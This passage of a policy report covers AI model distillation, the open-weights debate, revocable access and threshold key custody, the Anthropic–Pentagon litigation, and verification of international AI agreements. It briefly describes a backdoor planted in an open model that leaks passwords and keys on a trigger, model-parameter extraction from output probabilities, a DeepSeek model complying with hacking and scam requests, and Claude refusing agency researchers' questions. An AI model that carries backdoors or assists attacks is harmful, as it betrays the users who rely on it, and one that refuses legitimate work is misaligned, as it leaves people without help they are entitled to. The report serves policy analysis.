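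Developers disagree about how much of this is wrong. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July with signatories from across the industry, defends distillation as a widely used technique. It distinguishes distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" and recommends targeted legal and commercial measures against those efforts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't sign the letter but accepts that recommendation in a reply published by Anthropic. However, he thinks large-scale distillation can partly make up for Chinese developers' shortage of chips and bring them within a few months of American developers, and he wants the government to crack down on it.

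An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses proposals to put the companies responsible on the Entity List, impose sanctions or prosecute people. It argues that these penalties don't reduce the rewards in China, where cities compete to subsidise AI companies. American penalties would probably deter a company with customers and suppliers abroad more than one that sells mainly in China.

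*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a technical proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, concerns information richer than ordinary answers, such as the exact probability a model gives each possible next word. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used such probabilities to recover the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

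In Das's design, the protected machine may compute this information freely, but it has to pass a separate check before anything leaves. The check covers who is asking, where the data is going and how much that user has already received. If a customer is allowed 100 such outputs, the system must refuse any more after the hundredth, even if someone restores an older snapshot of the machine in which the count was 20. Every way out of the machine, including debugging tools and links to other chips, has to go through the same check, because an attacker would otherwise use one that doesn't.

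Das says the design doesn't stop a customer from training on ordinary answers, so it would not have blocked most of what Anthropic described. The document is one inventor's draft, and anyone may submit a draft to the task force. It specifies no protocol or hardware, and it expires on 10 March 2027 unless Das renews it.

### The debate over open weights

The US and Chinese governments both considered restricting open weights in 2026. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the Trump administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies and that Beijing was reportedly weighing export restrictions. An open letter aimed at Washington grew from 25 signatories to 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

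Hardly anyone in this debate claims that a release can be undone. Even the letter describes published weights as "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions as difficult to trace or reverse. Participants disagree about how much that matters and to whom.

For people worried about misuse, publishing a model's weights makes a mistake permanent. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable, and that a model that passes a badly designed test spreads worldwide for anyone to adapt. A later CNAS article (2026) reports that when an American government testing centre asked a DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, the model complied every time, while comparable American models refused nearly all of the requests. A developer that finds such a weakness in a hosted model can correct it for every user that day.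 If the weights are published, the developer can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need capable models too. Amodei doubts that the help to defenders would offset the help to attackers, because he thinks a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine programme takes years even in the best case. The letter's argument looks stronger in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days.

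Much of the weights' appeal to customers is that nobody can recall them. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June showed customers how quickly they could lose a hosted model. According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the next day and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. A hospital with such a copy would not need a renewal from anyone and could keep the exact version it had tested. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* stresses the second advantage for companies that build a model into their daily work.

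This independence has limits. Another article in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telephone equipment it once supplied to Ethiopia, which later struggled to do without it. The weights are free, but they are useless without chips, software and people who can maintain them, and a country may get all of these from the same place.

Supporters also argue that openness lets outsiders find flaws. Researchers can run experiments on open weights that no hosted service allows, including many of the unlearning tests. But flaws can go unnoticed even when outsiders can inspect the model. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models using a public dataset and a rented chip. When an attacker's trigger appeared, the model leaked a project's passwords and keys. The company's researchers thought almost none of the security tools companies run today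 would detect the backdoor.

Few of the participants publicly defend outright bans. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban could be implemented at all. For models that are already public, the recall arithmetic suggests that it could not, at least against individuals. A government could stop cloud companies from hosting a model and large firms from using it, because it knows who they are. Amodei objects that these are the wrong targets, because a terrorist is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. Brookings calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest threat to the country's lead in AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the amount of money going into closed models.

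Rules that apply before release are more promising, because the developer still has the only copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness based on how risky a model proves in testing. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tech Policy Press similarly opposes both bans and any exemption for open models. The tests are the weak point in all of these proposals, as CNAS says. A regulator that is unsure about a hosted model can approve it and watch what happens, but it can't undo the release of open weights.

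China has gone furthest towards controls of this kind. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restrictions would cover the weights of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. Exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences, so the draft doesn't necessarily end open releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to begin registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights.

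The draft does not cover technology that is already public. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can therefore keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but may have no right to its successor. A hospital that chose an open model for continuity would then have a model that nobody could take away, but its developer might never update it.

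## Who holds the power to grant and revoke

Whenever access is revocable, someone has the power to end it, and may do so for bad reasons as well as good ones.

| How access ends | Who decides | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses requests to a hosted model | Developer | It cuts off a customer over a bill that it got wrong |
| The key broker stops renewing a lease | Whoever runs the broker | An employee takes a bribe |
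| The chip maker revokes a chip's certificate | Chip maker | Every protected model on that chip stops, whoever licensed it |
| A government orders a developer to stop serving customers | Government | A diplomatic quarrel shuts down a ward's software |
| A data owner refuses to run a researcher's program | Data owner | It blocks research that might embarrass it |

No party is an obvious choice to decide alone. The developer probably knows the most about how people misuse its model, but it is a party to any dispute with a customer. The customer is unlikely to revoke its own permission. A government answers to voters, though perhaps not to those in the customer's country. An independent custodian has less at stake, but its staff can make mistakes, and a court can order it to act. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the developer and the custodian both sign the policy, but a single broker still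 decides on each release.

### Three holders out of five

Threshold control spreads the decision among several holders. Any $k$ of the $n$ holders can act together, and fewer than $k$ can do nothing. Adi Shamir published the standard method for sharing a secret key this way in 1979. If three of five holders must agree, whoever sets up the scheme picks a curve

$$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2$$

where $s$ is the key and $a$ and $b$ are random numbers. The five holders receive $f(1)$ to $f(5)$. Three points determine the curve, so any three holders can calculate $s$. Two points fit some curve for every possible key, so two holders learn nothing. If $s$ is 7, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 2, holders 1, 2 and 3 receive 12, 21 and 34, and they recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

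Each holder can check the hospital server's attestation and encrypt its share of the key so that only the approved software on that server can read it. The software then combines three shares in protected memory, so no holder has to assemble the key. This arrangement limits the developer's power to cut the hospital off. The developer can still supply others, because it has the original weights and can encrypt another copy for anyone.

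Suppose each holder is available 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three can act is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.9^j \, 0.1^{5-j} \approx 0.991$$

If each holder also has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.9 and 0.95 in place of 0.1 gives the chance of a corrupt quorum, about 0.12 percent. Other thresholds give very different results:

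| Holders needed, out of 5 | Chance that enough are available | Chance that enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

A single holder would be available 90 percent of the time and have a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, so requiring three of five holders is better for both availability and protection against corruption.

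### Holders who fail together

These figures hold only if the holders are independent, which is hard to arrange. If three of the five work for the same company, and there is a 5 percent chance that its managers order them to misuse their shares, the chance of a corrupt quorum is at least 5 percent, more than 40 times the figure in the table.

Shared suppliers cause similar trouble. If all five holders rent servers from one cloud company that is down 1 percent of the time, the chance of finding a quorum falls from 99.1 to about 98.2 percent. A bug in signing software that all five use could expose every share at once.

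Holders in the same country answer to the same government. If three of the five were in the United States, a single order could make all three refuse to renew the hospital's lease, as one letter made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Spreading the holders across five countries prevents this but makes the arrangement slower and more expensive, and export law may forbid some holders from taking part.

### Different numbers for granting and revoking

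A key released to the wrong customer usually can't be taken back. Wrongly suspending the hospital's model is easier to reverse, although patients may suffer in the meantime. So it makes sense to require approval from more holders for the first release than for a short suspension. Permanently ending a licence does more damage than suspending it and should need wider agreement.

With leases, the number of holders needed to grant permission determines how many are needed to revoke it. If $k$ of $n$ holders must approve each renewal, any $n - k + 1$ can end the lease by refusing. With five holders and a threshold of three, any three can end it. A threshold of four, which looks more cautious, lets any two shut down the hospital's model.

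The developer can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for the first release and for renewals. It might require four of five holders to release the key but only two to renew the lease, so four would have to refuse before the hospital lost its model. Two holders could still call a 48-hour suspension if the others had agreed in advance to respect it. But two corrupt holders could also keep renewing a revoked customer's lease, and the chance of that is 2.3 percent rather than 0.12 percent.

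### The customer's case against revocable models

Customers of ordinary software and cloud services have already lost access because of sanctions and mistakes. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. That July, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored service about a week after the cutoff.

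Revoking access by mistake can do as much harm as revoking it deliberately. In May 2024, a configuration mistake at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. The fund's services were down for about a week. Backups it kept with another company helped it recover.

A ministry that leases a foreign model on foreign chips is exposed to the developer, the chip maker and the governments of both. Each may have a good reason to want the power to shut the system off, but the ministry has to plan for any of them using it.

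### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US defence department was partly about whether a developer could disable or alter a model that a customer was already using.

The department had used special versions of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

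The government's first claim was that Anthropic could interfere directly. In March, it told a California court that the company might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour before or during military operations if Anthropic thought the department was crossing the company's red lines, according to Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company denied having this power, telling the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no kill switch.

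In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model doesn't change by itself, that the company can't see what the department asks it, and that only a contract enforces the limits on use. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the department test before approving. This evidence came from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not rebut it.

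The government's position also changed. On 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told Judge Lin that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its true concern. She replied that many software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

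The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required a hostile motive. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin had discussed what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem.

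The majority answered the kill switch argument by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the opinion that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He had made a similar point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

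AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that case. It argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

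On the evidence in both cases, Anthropic could not switch off the copies the department was running. The department still depended on Anthropic for new versions, as it would on any other developer. A customer that wants to avoid this dependence has to be able to change suppliers.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

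### Notice, reasons and appeal

A contract can make revocation less dangerous for the customer. The simplest protection is a notice period, but it also gives a dishonest customer more time with the model. With 30 days' notice, a 24-hour lease and a one-hour grace period, a hospital could keep using the model for up to about 31 days after the developer decided to revoke access.

The developer will therefore want an exception for emergencies, and the contract has to define them narrowly. The defence department claimed urgency and gave Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court considered any error harmless, because the department sent its supporting documents on 19 March and Anthropic could answer them. On 3 June, the defence secretary refused to reconsider. Judge Lin, by contrast, found that the government had shown no urgency and should have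 heard Anthropic first. The hospital's contract might define an emergency as evidence, confirmed by a second holder, that someone had extracted a decryption key.

The developer should also have to give its reasons. The law that Judge Lin applied required the defence secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The official who assessed the risk was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. A developer can avoid that conflict of interest by having someone who is not involved in contract negotiations judge whether the hospital has broken the rules.

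An appeal is useful only if it is quick. The Washington court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. A hospital needs an arbitrator who can decide within days, and a rule that the model keeps running until the arbitrator decides, unless there is evidence of theft.

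### Escrow and a fallback

In escrow, a neutral third party holds something and hands it over if agreed conditions are met. Businesses have long used it for source code, in case a software supplier goes bankrupt. For an encrypted model, the escrow agent could hold a share of the power to renew the lease.

Suppose the developer, the hospital and an arbitrator each hold one share, and any two can renew the lease. Normally the developer and the hospital renew it. If the developer refuses without good reason, the hospital and the arbitrator can renew it. If the hospital has broken the contract, the arbitrator sides with the developer and the lease runs out. The arbitrator never needs to see the weights and acts only if there is a dispute.

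Escrow covers only the version the hospital already has. It also can't protect the hospital from a government with authority over both the developer and the arbitrator. The hospital therefore still needs its fallback model, which runs without a lease. Staff should practise using it, perhaps one day a month on one ward, or they will discover its weaknesses during an emergency. The defence department gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that a large organisation can take months to change models.

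### Rival states

Two rival governments can't rely on an arbitrator in the same way, because no court can force both to obey. They would need an arrangement in which each can see for itself what the other is doing.

One proposal is to keep weights in a few places that both sides can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making it internationally verifiable that weights do not leave a particular data centre. The security would also have to protect against insiders, because the host government might try to remove a copy. The paper also considers encrypting weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but warns that those chips may not be secure enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) presents hardware-enforced custody more optimistically, as something that could support verifiable commitments about how states deploy models.

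Threshold control could turn this into joint custody. If each state held one of two shares, and the model needed both for every renewal, either state could stop it. That would suit an agreement to pause a dangerous model, but it would be much less attractive for a model that runs one side's hospitals. A neutral third holder would help, if the two states could agree on one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat several at once. One layer uses security features inside the chips to log traces of what they do. Another uses network taps, which intercept data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. A third uses sensors to measure things such as power use. The remaining layers rely on people, including whistleblowers.

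Each side will suspect equipment the other has built, so the paper suggests devices that both have vetted. One way to vet them is to build a batch of 20, let the suspicious side pick ten at random to take apart, and install the rest. If five of the 20 contained a hidden backdoor, the chance of missing all five would be about 1.6 percent. If only one did, the chance of missing it would be 50 percent, so the batch would have to be safe even with one bad device.

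### Counting uranium, chips and files

Supporters of international AI agreements often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the agency combines inspections, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples with accounts that track nuclear material from production to storage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) matches these methods with checks on chips. A chip registry would correspond to the material accounts, power monitoring to environmental sampling, and controls on chip suppliers to limits on uranium enrichment.

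Nuclear accounting rests on a simple balance:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

The table applies it to three invented sites after a theft. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough to make a bomb.

| | Uranium-235 | AI chips | A weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg | 10,000 | 1 copy |
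| Receipts | 200 kg | 2,000 | 0 |
| Shipments | 180 kg | 500 | 0 |
| Closing stock after a theft | 495 kg | 11,436 | 1 copy |
| Missing | 25 kg | 64 | 0 |

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one way, because an inspector can count them exactly, while every measurement of nuclear material has some error. They are harder to catch in transit because they aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't pick them up. An inventory can't reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

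States can apply the same balance to computing time. The 11,436 chips left at the site could supply about 8.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared jobs and idle time account for all but 80,000 chip-hours, inspectors can ask how those were used. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than 30 times as many, so a secret training run of V3's size would be hard to hide in a single month's accounts. But 80,000 chip-hours would be enough to run the one-terabyte model on 16 chips for nearly seven months. This accounting is therefore much better at revealing large training runs than the use of a stolen model.

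*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends comparing an AI agency to the IAEA against critics who point out that software is intangible. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states expanded them over decades. An AI agency could grow in the same way. This is a good answer to the objection that such an agency would start out too weak, but growth would not let inspectors count copies of software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that a proposal with nothing physical to inspect imitates the IAEA's form but lacks the source of its knowledge. An agreement therefore has to focus on chips and computing time, and on securing weights before anyone takes them.

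The nuclear precedent is also a warning about who would hold the power to grant and revoke access. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons and forbid them to others, an arrangement that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes as structural domination. Under an AI agreement, the countries that make the chips and the leading models would probably have a similar advantage. A government ministry in another country would have even less chance of appealing a revocation than a hospital with a good contract.

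An inspection that finds a violation doesn't reverse it. In the 1990s, the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations about its nuclear material. North Korea later left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.
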